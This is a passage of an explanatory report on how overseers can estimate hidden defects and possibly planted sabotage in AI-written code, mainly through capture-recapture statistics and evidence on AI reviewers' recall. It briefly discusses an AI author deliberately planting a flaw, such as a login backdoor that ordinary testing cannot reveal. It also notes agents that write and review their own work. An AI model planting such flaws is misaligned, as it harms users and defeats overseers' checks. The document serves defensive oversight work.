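# Estimating hidden defects and possible sabotage in AI-written code

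## What an overseer of AI-written code needs to estimate

Software defect estimation is the practice of using the results of reviews and tests to infer how many defects remain in a program. Engineers have worked on the problem since the early 1970s, nearly always with human-written code. In 2026, AI agents (language models that write, run and revise code over many steps with little human input) produce a large part of the new code at some companies. Here, "overseer" means the person or organisation that must decide whether that code is fit to use.

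The basic terms are easiest to see in a small function that a bank might use to take money out of an account:

```python
def withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount > balance:
        raise ValueError("insufficient funds")
    return balance - amount
```

With a balance of 100, the function correctly returns 70 for an amount of 30 and correctly stops with an error for an amount of 150. For an amount of −50, it wrongly returns 150, increasing the customer's balance. The missing check for negative amounts is a defect, meaning a fault in code that makes it behave wrongly under some condition, whatever the fault's cause. The wrong balance is a failure, meaning wrong behaviour observed when the program runs. One defect can cause many failures, or none if, for instance, the web page that sends amounts to this function blocks minus signs.

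A planted flaw is a defect that the code's author, human or AI, put there deliberately to cause harm or give access. The function above would look the same whether its author forgot the check or left it out so that an accomplice could fill an account. An overseer can repair the defect without knowing which happened, but the answer should strongly affect what the overseer believes about the rest of that author's code.

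A reviewer is a human or AI model that reads code and reports defects. Suppose a codebase has 50 functions, ten of which contain one defect each, and a reviewer flags nine functions, six of them defective and three correct. The reviewer's recall, the share of defects that the reviewer finds, is 6/10, or 60%. The false-positive rate, the share of correct functions that the reviewer flags, is 3/40, or 7.5%. The overseer can check the nine reports by hand and learn that six are real. Recall is harder to estimate because it depends on the total number of defects, including the four that nobody has found.

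### Three separate questions

People who ask whether a program is "good enough" often treat three questions as one: how many defects remain, how likely the program is to fail in use, and whether it contains even one planted flaw.

Let N be the number of remaining defects, and let pᵢ be the probability that a single request triggers defect i. These probabilities depend on the operational profile, the distribution of inputs that the program receives in real use. The probability θ that a request causes a failure is at most p₁ + p₂ + … + pN, and equals that sum when no request triggers more than one defect. An overseer who knows N but not the pᵢ therefore knows very little about θ, and neither N nor θ measures how much damage a failure does.

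Suppose three payment services each handle a million requests a day. Service A has 200 cosmetic defects, such as a misspelt message, and each appears on one request in ten million. Service B has one defect, which charges the customer twice on one request in a thousand. Service C also has one defect, which its author planted so that the login accepts anyone who sends a particular 128-bit number. An ordinary request would contain that number by chance with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

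| Service | Defects remaining | Failures per day in ordinary use | Planted flaw present |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | about 20, all cosmetic | no |
| B | 1 | about 1,000 double charges | no |
| C | 1 | none | yes |

A has by far the most defects of the three. A diligent team could remove 190 of them, or 95%, which would spare customers 19 crooked receipts a day. Judged by failures in ordinary use, B is the worst and C looks perfect, even though an outsider can get into C at will. A failure probability assumes that nobody chooses inputs to trigger the defect. That is usually true of customers but not of attackers, who can exploit an accidental hole as well as a planted one, so a program with no planted flaw may still be insecure.

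The planted-flaw question also differs from the other two in that it has a yes-or-no answer. An estimate of "about five defects, give or take three" may be adequate for planning another month of testing, but it doesn't help someone who needs to know whether any flaws were planted.

### How much code AI writes, and how much of it people read

The highest figure for a major company comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, which filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) for a stock-market listing on 26 October. Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the amended filing that Europa Press described in *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). The average daily volume of code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping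 to build the next version* that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at the company in August. Anthropic sells Claude and is probably near the top of the range, so its figures are a poor guide to the average bank or hospital.

Figures from Meta are less extreme, and they are more useful for studying review because they come from the company's own logs. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lines of code in each change a human submitted rose by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer rose by 51%. Together, these increases mean roughly three times as much code per developer for somebody to read. The paper attributes more than 80% of the growth in changes to AI agents. Over the same period, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting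 for review.

Developers elsewhere describe the same difficulty. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those who could compare, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-assisted authoring arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Reviews that were less thorough than developers wanted had become more common according to 47%, and less common according to 19%. Developers who used AI reviewers reported slightly more difficulty than those who did not, perhaps because people with the longest queues are the first to try them. Even so, 78% thought that AI had improved the quality of their reviews. An overseer would want a measurement of recall, the share of defects that reviews catch, rather than developers' opinions of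 it.

Some code gets hardly any reading. Half of the pull requests (proposed changes that await approval) written by agents drew no review comments, compared with 37.9% of those written by humans, according to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026). The difference persists after an adjustment for size: 34.5% of human pull requests drew more than 20 comments per thousand changed lines, compared with 27.8% of the agents'. Agents might still draw fewer comments because they get easier jobs. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) covers a survey of 377 engineers and managers, in which 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software and 47% said that their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so its results deserve less weight.

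Economic data support the same conclusion less directly. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and estimated that interactive coding agents raised developers' lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and software releases by only 20%. They attribute the smaller gains at later stages to human bottlenecks such as review. Wordier code from agents may explain part of the difference, but a slow human stage would also produce this pattern.

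### What kinds of defect AI-written code contains

The evidence here is thinner, and much of it concerns models that developers have since replaced. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) sorted 86,726 faulty programs that seven models had written in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 52,669 did not compile, meaning they could not be translated into a runnable program, and the other 34,057 stopped with an error while running. All the models commonly made simple mistakes, such as undeclared variables, missing library imports and values of the wrong type. The programs also often lacked basic checks on their input and memory use. The hole in the withdrawal function is a defect of this kind.

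These results describe the defects that are easiest to find. The models were given programming-contest problems and included GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are well behind current systems. An agent that compiles and runs its own work will remove most undeclared variables before any overseer sees the code. Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that finished but gave a wrong answer, because judging those requires knowing what the program was for. Such programs are a large part of what an overseer in late 2026 has to worry about.

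The best recent evidence on that harder class comes from reviewers' own reports. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 40% of respondents said they met subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted authoring, and 26% said less often. Only a few hundred people answered each of these comparison questions. Some of this code passes its tests. One developer described a change that fixed the problem at hand but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team noticed only after merging it. Respondents reported no clear change in how often code broke the house style, and they saw the same mistake recur across pull requests somewhat less often than before. If these impressions are right, subtle errors have become more frequent without a matching increase in the untidiness that used to put reviewers on guard.

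Models also reproduce old mistakes. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) gave seven now-dated models the opening lines of real Java files, up to the point where a programmer had once made an error, and had them write the next line. Of the buggy lines they wrote, 44.44% were identical to the historical bug. The obvious explanation is that the models' training data included the faulty version. A reviewer model with similar training might well mistake the same line for normal code, which is a problem for any method that compares different reviewers' findings.

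### Why a clean report is not an estimate

Overseers commonly receive a report that the tests pass and the reviewer found nothing. They would receive the same report about the withdrawal function if its only two tests used amounts of 30 and 150 and the reviewer did not think of negative numbers.

An overseer needs to know a reviewer's recall to judge how strongly an empty report counts as evidence against defects. Suppose the reviewer finds each defect with probability r, the recall, independently of the others. If the code contains N defects, the chance that the reviewer finds none of them is (1 − r)ᴺ. If the code has five defects and recall is 90%, that chance is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, so an empty report is very strong evidence against there being five defects. If recall is 10%, the chance is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so an empty report tells the overseer almost nothing.

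The same problem arises when the reviewer does find defects. Twelve confirmed defects suggest a total of about 15 if the reviewer's recall is 80%, which leaves three, but 40 if it is 30%, which leaves 28. The recall estimate has to come from outside the review.

The value of passing tests depends on how many there were, how the tester chose the inputs and whether the tests would have detected a fault. Another weakness is that the agent that wrote the code often wrote the tests too. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes an experiment in which a second agent that started afresh from the specification caught more artificial faults than the first agent's own tests did.

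Some companies already act on clean reports. Meta's system lets some changes into production without a human reading them first, provided that a risk model scores them as low-risk, an AI reviewer finds no sign of danger, and automatic checks pass. Adams and colleagues report that it has released more than 331,000 changes, which cause production incidents at one fiftieth of the rate of other changes. The low incident rate is reassuring about failures in use, but it is weak evidence about the AI reviewer's recall, because the system selects changes that looked safe to begin with, and even a poor reviewer would have a good record on those.

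### The methods and the data they need

Unlike a clean report, an estimate quantifies the remaining defects, gives a margin of error, and relies on assumptions that others can check. Engineers have several methods for producing one, developed mainly for accidental defects. Deliberately placed defects make each method less reliable in a different way.

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between reviewers' reports to estimate how many defects they all missed. It requires at least two separate reviews of the same code and a record of who found what. Seeding measures recall directly: the auditor inserts known defects (seeded defects) and counts how many the review catches. It requires artificial defects that are about as hard to find as the real ones. Mutation testing evaluates a test suite in a similar way. The auditor makes many copies of the program, each with one small change (mutants), and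 counts how many the tests detect. This requires the source code, the tests and a lot of computing time.

Reliability growth models fit a curve to the times at which failures or defects were found and extend it forward, so they need a dated log and some record of the amount of testing. Statistical bounds convert a run of tests with few or no failures into an upper limit on the chance of failure, provided the test inputs are drawn at random from the operational profile. In a random-sample audit, an examiner checks a small part of the code very closely, and the results are used to estimate what is in the rest. This requires a complete list of the code to sample from and an examiner whose recall is known.

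## Capture-recapture: estimating missed defects from the overlap between reviewers

Biologists developed capture-recapture to count animals without catching them all. They net some fish from a lake, mark them, put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch are marked. If most are, the first catch must have taken most of the fish in the lake. In code review, each reviewer is like one catch, and a defect that two reviewers list is like a fish caught twice.

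### The estimate from two reviewers

Suppose reviewer A finds 20 defects, reviewer B finds 15, and 10 defects are on both lists. B found half of A's defects. If B also found half of all the defects in the program, then the program contains 30.

In symbols, let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers that A and B find, m the number they have in common, and N the unknown total. Setting the two recalls equal gives the estimate, which the hat distinguishes from the true N:

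m / n₁ = n₂ / N, so N̂ = n₁n₂ / m = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

A and B found 25 different defects between them (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves five. Biologists call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, after two researchers who used it on ducks and fish. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, derive it from a two-by-two table with one unknown cell:

| | B found | B missed |
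|---|---|---|
| **A found** | 10 | 10 |
| **A missed** | 5 | ? |

If B is no more likely to find a defect because A found it, then B should find the same share of the defects in each row. B found half of the defects that A found, so the five that only B found should be half of those that A missed. The unknown cell is therefore five.

The formula breaks down when the lists have nothing in common, because m is then zero. It also tends to run high when m is small. In 1951 the statistician Douglas Chapman proposed a correction:

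N̂ = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = (21 × 16) / 11 − 1 ≈ 29.5

Chapman's formula always gives an estimate, but the estimate is not always useful. If A had found 20 defects and B had found 15, with none in common, the formula would have estimated 335 defects in total.

An estimate of 29.5 from only ten shared defects is not very precise. The usual formula for its variance is:

Var = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2)) = (21 × 16 × 10 × 5) / (121 × 12) ≈ 11.6

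The standard error is the square root of the variance, 3.4. A conventional 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 23 to 36. The lower end is impossible, since the reviewers have already found 25 defects. Statisticians avoid this by calculating an asymmetric interval for the number of missed defects. They divide and multiply the estimate, here 4.5, by exp(1.96 × √ln(1 + Var/4.5²)), or about 3.7. That gives 1 to 17 missed defects, and 26 to 42 defects in total.

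The same two lists give a single estimate of five remaining defects and an interval of one to 17. The single figure is much more reassuring than the interval, which is why Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend intervals over single figures. The interval accounts only for chance in which defects each reviewer noticed. It doesn't widen if the reviewers compared notes beforehand, or if half the defects are nearly impossible to see.

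### What has to be true for the estimate to work

The set of defects must stay fixed during the review, so all reviewers should read the same version of the code. If A finds 20 defects and an agent repairs them before B starts, B can't find any of them, and the overlap will be zero however good the two reviewers are.

Somebody must also confirm that the reported defects are real and correctly identify which reports describe the same defect. Suppose A and B describe two of their ten shared defects so differently that the overseer counts them as four. The overlap falls to eight, the estimated total rises to 37.5, and the estimate of missed defects goes from five to more than ten. Five false alarms on B's list would raise B's count to 20 and the estimated total to 40, with ten missed. In reviews of requirements documents, one defect can show up in several places. *A Comprehensive Evaluation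 of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) used lists from which two people had removed such duplicates.

Independence is harder to arrange. If reviewers talk to each other, they report more defects in common, which raises m and lowers the estimate. If they divide the work, with one looking for security holes and the other for arithmetic errors, they report fewer defects in common and the estimate is too high. Dependence, the tendency to find and miss the same defects, can also arise without any contact between reviewers, for example when two AI reviewers have similar training.

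The remaining assumption, that all defects are equally easy to find, is almost never true. A defect's capture probability is the chance that a given reviewer finds it in one run, and statisticians call differences in capture probability between defects "heterogeneity". Heterogeneity can make the estimate much too low, as in one case that El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated. A document has ten easy defects, which each reviewer finds with probability 0.72, and 20 hard ones, which each finds with probability 0.08. On average, two reviewers find 8.8 defects each and have 5.3 in common. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 8.8² / 5.3, or a little under 15, when the true number is 30. Together the reviewers find about 12 different defects, so the estimate implies that two or three remain, when about 18 do.

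The estimate is too low because the defects that A finds are mostly easy ones. B's recall is about 60% on those but only 29% on all 30 defects, and the formula uses the 60% as if it applied to all 30. The bias would disappear if either reviewer were equally likely to find every defect, since that reviewer's list would then be a fair sample of the whole, but few reviewers are like that. B can be much weaker than A without biasing the estimate, as long as B is equally likely to find every defect.

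### Models for unequal defects and unequal reviewers

Biologists had the same trouble with animals, some of which are much shyer of traps than others. They developed a family of four models, which software researchers took over. If pᵢⱼ is the probability that reviewer i finds defect j, the models differ as follows:

| Model | Defects | Reviewers | pᵢⱼ |
|---|---|---|---|
| M0 | equally hard | equally skilled | p |
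| Mt | equally hard | differ in skill | pᵢ |
| Mh | differ in difficulty | equally skilled | pⱼ |
| Mth | differ in difficulty | differ in skill | pᵢ × pⱼ |

The "h" stands for heterogeneity and the "t" for time, because trapping conditions change from day to day. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate belongs to Mt. Even Mth, the most general of the four, can't represent specialists, such as a reviewer who is excellent on security and poor on arithmetic, because it multiplies a reviewer's chance of finding every defect by the same skill factor. Biologists also have models for animals that learn to like or avoid traps. Briand and colleagues left those models out because they depend on the order of the catches, and reviewers who work separately have no natural order.

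A model describes how reviewers find defects, and an estimator is a formula that uses their lists to estimate the number of defects. The two main estimators for Mh use counts of how many defects were reported by exactly one reviewer, exactly two, and so on. Let D be the number of different defects found, k the number of reviewers, f₁ the number of singletons (defects that exactly one reviewer reported) and f₂ the number that exactly two reported.

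The jackknife estimator, which Burnham and Overton published in 1978, starts from a simple experiment on the data. Remove one reviewer's list and count how many defects disappear from the combined total. Only that reviewer's singletons do, so the average loss over all k reviewers is f₁/k. If the number of missed defects shrinks in proportion to 1/k as reviewers are added, this loss is enough to work out where the total would end up with an unlimited number of them:

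N̂ = D + f₁(k − 1)/k

This is the simplest version. Higher-order versions also use f₂, f₃ and so on, and a statistical test chooses among them.

Anne Chao's estimator, from 1987, has a different extra term:

N̂ = D + f₁² / (2f₂)

In one example, four reviewers find 30 different defects, of which 12 were reported by only one reviewer, nine by two, six by three and three by all four. The jackknife estimates a total of 30 + 12 × 3/4 = 39, and Chao's estimator gives 30 + 144/18 = 38. Under M0, which treats all defects as equally hard to find, the most likely total is 32. The lists contain more defects found by only one reviewer, and more found by all four, than 32 equally hard defects would usually produce. This suggests a mixture of hard and easy defects, so eight or nine missed defects is a more believable estimate than two.

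Chao's extra term is best understood as a minimum. Under Mh, the expected number of defects that nobody finds is f₀ = Σ(1 − pⱼ)ᵏ, and f₁ and f₂ have similar sums for their expected values. A standard result on sums of products, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, then ties the three together:

f₀ ≥ ((k − 1)/k) × f₁² / (2f₂)

The two sides are equal only when every defect has the same capture probability. A defect that reviewers almost never notice adds nearly one to f₀ and almost nothing to f₁ or f₂. A thousand such defects could be in a program without changing how the reviewers' lists look. No formula based on those lists can rule them out, so the result is a lower bound.

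Chao's usual formula omits the factor (k − 1)/k, which is close to one when there are many reviewers. With four reviewers, including it would reduce the estimate in the example from 38 to 36. With two, omitting it doubles the estimated number of missed defects when all defects are equally hard to find. El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated such a case, in which each reviewer had a 45% chance of finding each defect. The two reviewers together would miss about 30% of the defects, and Chao's estimate of the total was typically 32% too high.

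Chao's estimator is also undefined when f₂ is zero. Statisticians often replace the extra term with f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), which is always defined and makes the estimate in the example 36.6.

### From wildlife to software

Harlan Mills of IBM brought the idea to software in 1972, using defects he had planted as the marked fish. A year later, S. L. Basin compared the defects found by two testers instead of planting any. Stephen Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs extended the method to reviews in 1992, applying it to software designs that several people had read separately before meeting to discuss them. In most of the 13 reviews they described, the readers found between 20 and 50 defects.

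The Bell Labs team didn't know how many defects the designs contained. According to Briand and colleagues, the team asked the reviewers whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the reviewers thought they did. This is weak support, because the reviewers had no extra information about the defects they had all missed.

Later researchers used material with a known number of errors. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, had people look for 38 spelling and grammar errors in ordinary text, and the standard Mt estimate was too low. They then divided the errors into those that more than 40% of readers had found and those that fewer had found, and estimated each group separately. This improved the estimate, but it was still too low. When they put the errors found by only one reader in their own group, the estimate became too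 high.

Runeson and Wohlin (1998) moved on to programs in C for *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*. Using past reviews to choose where to divide the groups made the estimates significantly better. For these programs, the uncorrected Mt estimate was too high rather than too low. Runeson and Wohlin attributed this to the reviewers having found nearly all the defects, which left almost no room to underestimate.

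### How accurate the estimates have been

The most thorough test with professional reviewers, by Briand and colleagues, reused data from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. In those experiments, software professionals read requirements documents of 16 to 27 pages. One document described a cash machine, one described a parking garage, and two described software for satellite ground stations. The experimenters had put back 15 to 29 defects in each document that people had made or found during the original work. Six to eight people read each version.

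Briand and colleagues then formed every possible team of two to six from those readers and applied six estimators to each team's lists. They measured the relative error, (N̂ − N)/N, which is −50% if the estimate is half the true number. With small teams the estimates were much too low:

| Reviewers | M0, maximum likelihood | Mt, maximum likelihood | Mh, jackknife |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −36% | −45% | −52% |
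| 3 | −28% | −34% | −28% |

The figures are medians, so half the teams did worse. The jackknife's poor result with two reviewers is partly due to its formula. It adds at most half of the defects that only one reviewer found to the total found, so its estimate cannot exceed 1.5 times that total. If two reviewers find a third of the defects, the jackknife's estimate will be at most half the true number.

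With four or more reviewers, the estimators that allow for some defects being easier to find than others had median errors of 5% to 16%. Also allowing for differences in reviewers' skill did not clearly improve the estimates, perhaps because the NASA readers were all experienced. Briand and colleagues advised using at least four reviewers and the jackknife. Chao's estimator for Mh had a similar median error, but the Chao estimators were occasionally far off. The worst overestimate from any three-person team was 15 times the true number.

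Chao's estimator for Mh also failed to produce an estimate more often than the jackknife, because it needs at least one defect that exactly two reviewers found. It failed for 12.8% of teams with fewer than four reviewers and 3.9% of larger teams. With four reviewers and fewer than 12 defects, it failed in 20.2% of cases and the jackknife in 1.1%, a difference that matters for small pieces of code. Accuracy improved little once a document had 12 defects or more.

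Capture-recapture estimates are usually too low, so an obvious remedy is to scale them up using the average error from past reviews. Briand and colleagues tried this on each document with a factor calculated from the others. The correction brought the overall median error close to zero, but with two reviewers it multiplied the variance of the jackknife's errors by 3.7. For individual documents, estimates that had been far too low were still too low, and those that had been nearly right were now too high.

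These results rest on about 25 readers and eight versions of four documents, and teams that shared members were bound to give similar answers. The documents were in English, not code. Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* lists what the full groups found in the same experiments, including sessions in which readers used a different technique. One group found six of 18 defects and another found all 15. Because groups of similar size can find anywhere from a third to all of the defects, an overseer needs an estimate of how many were missed.

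Padberg's main complaint is that the methods give no indication when an estimate is wildly wrong. His alternative compares a new review with past reviews of similar documents whose defect totals are known. On half of the NASA data its average error was 6.6%, and on the other half it gave no estimate because its confidence was too low. Getting no estimate half the time is inconvenient, but it's better than getting a precise one that can't be trusted. The method also needs comparable past reviews, which a team working with a new AI agent won't have.

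For two reviewers the best evidence is from El-Emam and Laitenberger, who simulated 1,000 reviews in each of 48 conditions. Every document had 30 defects, and the conditions varied the mix of easy and hard ones and the skill of the two reviewers. A selection shows where the estimates hold up and where they don't:

| Defects | Chance that each reviewer finds a defect | Chapman, median error | Lincoln-Petersen, no answer |
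|---|---|---|---|
| 30 easy | 72% | 0% | 0 in 1,000 |
| 30 easy | 45% | −3% | 2 in 1,000 |
| 30 easy | 27% | −17% | 106 in 1,000 |
| 20 easy, 10 hard | 72% and 8% | −27% | 0 in 1,000 |
| 10 easy, 20 hard | 72% and 8% | −53% | 2 in 1,000 |
| 30 hard | 3% | −93% | 971 in 1,000 |

Chapman's formula always gave an estimate, and its median error was at or below zero in all 48 conditions. It worked well when reviewers found nearly half of the defects or more and the defects were about equally hard to find. When most of the defects were hard to find, having skilled reviewers didn't improve the estimates much. Estimates are worst when reviewers rarely find anything, because two short lists with no overlap look much like the lists from a program with few defects.

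El-Emam and Laitenberger consider Chapman's formula a reasonable choice for two reviewers, while Briand and colleagues, a group that shares members with the first, advise against using any of the estimators with only two. They disagree less than it seems, because they used different criteria. Briand and colleagues judged the methods by the size of their errors and didn't accept a typical error above 20%, whereas El-Emam and Laitenberger judged them mainly by whether they led to the right decision on whether to review the work again.

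Later studies complicated the advice on which estimator to use more than the advice on how many reviewers to use. *The effect of the number of inspectors on the defect estimates* (2008) used data from 73 reviewers, far more than any earlier evaluation, to work out how many are needed to come within 5% to 20% of the true total. Sample-coverage estimators, a newer group, did better than the jackknife on these data. They estimate how complete a review is from how often reviewers report the same defects.

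Most evaluations rely on defects that researchers planted in a document, which may be easier or harder to find than the ones people make by accident. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, tested the method on requirements that students had written for real projects in a final-year course. The estimates were too low after one round of review, as in most earlier work, but too high after a second. An overseer therefore can't assume that the true number of defects always exceeds the estimate, although it usually will after a single review.

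A 2004 survey by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most evaluations recommended Mh with the jackknife, and that reports of everyday use were scarce. One of the few is a case study by Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues, *Estimating the number of components with defects*, which counted faulty components instead of individual defects. It used the estimates to help decide when software was ready for release and concluded that the methods "work quite well". The lack of practical experience is a weakness because a method that works when researchers confirm and match every report may do worse when a busy team does the matching.

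### Deciding whether to review again

A team rarely needs the number of missed defects for its own sake. It wants to know whether to pass the code on or review it again, so it can set a minimum recall Q and pass the code if:

D / N̂ ≥ Q

El-Emam and Laitenberger used two values of Q from a literature survey: 57%, the average recall of code reviews, and 70%, which they treated as a standard for the best organisations. In the example of A and B, estimated recall is 25/29.5, or 85%, which meets both. A cautious overseer could instead use the upper end of the interval, 42 defects. Recall would then be 60%, which meets only the lower standard.

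A rough estimate can still lead to the right decision when recall is well away from the threshold. Suppose a document has 30 defects, the reviewers find 20, and the estimate is 20% too low, at 24. Estimated recall is 83% instead of the true 67%, but both are above the 57% threshold, so the team rightly passes the document. A large overestimate can also be harmless. If the reviewers find ten of the 30 and the estimate is 90, estimated recall is 11% instead of 33%, but both are below the threshold, so the team rightly reviews the document again.

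The same errors do matter near the threshold. If the reviewers find 14 of 30 defects, true recall is 47%, and the team should review again. But if the estimated total is 24, recall appears to be 58%, and the document passes. A single review usually produces an estimate that is too low, so most of the wrong decisions will be to pass code that needed another review. Briand and colleagues note that this is likely to be the more expensive kind of mistake.

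El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated reviews to count how often Chapman's formula led to the right decision, and compared it with the usual practice at the time, which was never to review anything twice. With 30 easy defects and a 27% chance of finding each, the formula was right in 49% of reviews at the lower threshold, compared with 10% for never reviewing again. When reviewers were good enough that most documents deserved to pass, the formula did worse than never reviewing again, by up to nine percentage points at the lower threshold and 16 at the higher one, because it sent some of those documents back. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe the overall results as not fully satisfying, with accuracy often below 70%.

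The results were worst when good reviewers faced hard defects. With ten easy defects, 20 hard ones and two skilled reviewers, true recall averaged 41%, so nearly every document needed a second review. Chapman's formula indicated one in only about 2% of cases, because the reviewers agreed so well on the easy defects that the formula estimated they had found almost everything. A threshold of 70% helped only a little, and the formula was still right in only 6% of those reviews.

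Asking the reviewers what share of the defects they think they found takes less effort than any of these calculations. Briand and colleagues cite a study in which such guesses had a median error of zero, so they were too high about as often as they were too low. They still wanted a formula as well, because other people can't easily check a decision based only on reviewers' opinions. A team with few reviewers could reasonably collect both estimates and review the code again if either is too low.

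## When the reviewers are AI models: shared blind spots and repeated runs

Researchers who studied human reviewers recommend using at least four, which is more than most teams can spare. AI models make this practical, because an overseer can run one model over the same code ten times in a night or have models from five companies read it once each. Every run produces a list of defects that can be used directly in the formulas. Extra lists narrow the margin of error, but they don't help if every reviewer misses the same defects.

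### Thirty defects or sixty

In the earlier example, reviewer A found 20 defects, reviewer B found 15, and ten were on both lists, which gave an estimate of 30. Suppose the program really contains 60 defects, and neither reviewer has any chance of finding 30 of them. The two lists would look exactly the same:

| | 30 defects in total | 60 in total, 30 invisible to both |
|---|---|---|
| Found by both | 10 | 10 |
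| Found only by A | 10 | 10 |
| Found only by B | 5 | 5 |
| Found by neither | 5 | 35 |

The overseer sees only the top three rows, which are identical, so the total cannot be determined from the data. Statisticians call such a total "not identified". A larger sample does not help. If every run of a model misses the same 30 defects, a hundred runs will only strengthen the evidence for the other 30.

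To choose between the columns, the overseer has to assume something about how strongly the reviewers depend on each other. One measure of this is the odds ratio, Γ. It compares B's odds of finding a defect that A found with B's odds of finding one that A missed. B found ten of A's defects and missed ten, so those odds are 1 to 1. Among the defects that A missed, B's odds are 5 to 5 in the left column and 5 to 35 in the right one, so Γ is 1 on the left and 7 on the right. For any value of Γ, the number that both reviewers missed is:

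missed by both = Γ × (only A × only B) / both = Γ × (10 × 5) / 10 = 5Γ

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate sets Γ to 1. Nothing in the two lists supports that choice over 7, or over 70.

Capture-recapture therefore estimates how many defects these reviewers could find with the tools and instructions they had, rather than how many the code contains. The two numbers may be close for a varied group of experienced people, but there is much less reason to expect that for ten runs of one model, which share their training and instructions.

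### What AI reviewers miss in real projects

Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, measured how large a share of defects AI reviewers can miss. From 20 open-source projects, they collected 2,457 defects that were present on 1 January 2025 and that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. Ten models searched the January 2025 versions for defects, without access to the later history.

GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort did best, finding 20.8% of the maintainers' defects at a cost of $1,185. Most other configurations found between 5% and 17%. All of these configurations divided each project into small groups of files and gave each group its own session. How many defects a model finds depends heavily on the set-up. When two of the models instead received whole projects and a simple prompt, each reported fewer than 100 defects across all 20 projects and found under 1% of the maintainers'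 defects.

In every configuration, at most 8.1% of the reports matched a defect the maintainers had fixed. Most of the other reports still seem to describe real defects. A panel of models, instructed to demonstrate each defect by running the code, confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports on which it reached a verdict. The panel may have confirmed slightly too many, because one of the researchers, who graded 180 reports without seeing its verdicts, confirmed 103, rejected 34 and was unsure about 43. The list of maintainers' defects also contains errors, since a manual check of 100 rejected 12.

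The models and the maintainers mostly found different defects. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the models' reports and 10% of the maintainers' fixes. Missing branches, where the code handles some kinds of supported input but not another, made up 8% of the models' reports and 18% of the maintainers' fixes. Maintainers also fixed more defects that appear only on a particular platform, or only when somebody looks at the output. Those are hard for a model to notice when it mainly reads code.

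### What repeated runs add

Paina and colleagues ran one model, Muse Spark 1.3, five times and another, GPT-5.6 Luna, ten times. After merging duplicates, each Muse Spark run contained about 7,770 findings, and two runs typically had 63% of their findings in common. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate from two such runs is 7,770 / 0.63, or about 12,300, but the five runs together produced 15,233 distinct findings. The two-run estimate was therefore too low even for this one model's findings, leaving aside any defects the model can't detect.

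Using all five runs does not solve the problem. Paina and colleagues fitted M0, the model from the earlier table in which every finding has the same chance of appearing in a run. They estimated that chance at 49.3% and the total number of findings at 15,761, of which the five runs had missed only 528. Yet the runs contained just 26.7% of the maintainers' defects and missed about 1,800. Even if all 528 remaining findings were among those 1,800, the estimated total would still exclude well over a thousand real defects.

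Treating the maintainers as the second reviewer gives a total several times as high as the one based on agreement between the model's own runs. The panel judged 71% of this model's reports to be real. If that held for all 15,233 findings, they would include about 10,800 defects, and if those were 26.7% of all defects, the 20 projects would contain about 40,000. This estimate is crude and probably too high, because models and maintainers look for different things and so overlap less than independent reviewers would.

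The equal-chance model also fits the runs very badly. For GPT-5.6 Luna, its fitted values and those of a better model imply these counts over ten runs:

| Findings that appear in | Equal-chance model | Stable-beta process |
|---|---|---|
| exactly one run | about 560 | about 2,950 |
| all ten runs | fewer than 1 | about 550 |

The actual runs followed the right-hand pattern, with a core of findings that kept recurring and a great many that appeared only once. A single probability shared by every finding can't produce that pattern. Paina and colleagues then tried a beta-binomial model, which keeps the pool finite but lets the probability vary from finding to finding. It fit much better but still decisively failed a standard test of fit for both AI models. There were more very rare findings than it could account for, and one parameter ended up at the limit the researchers had set. The estimated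 size of the pool therefore depended on that limit, so they didn't report an estimate.

A stable-beta process allows for as many rare findings as the data require. In this model, the number of findings whose chance of appearing in a run is close to p is proportional to:

p^(−1−σ) × (1 − p)^(c+σ−1)

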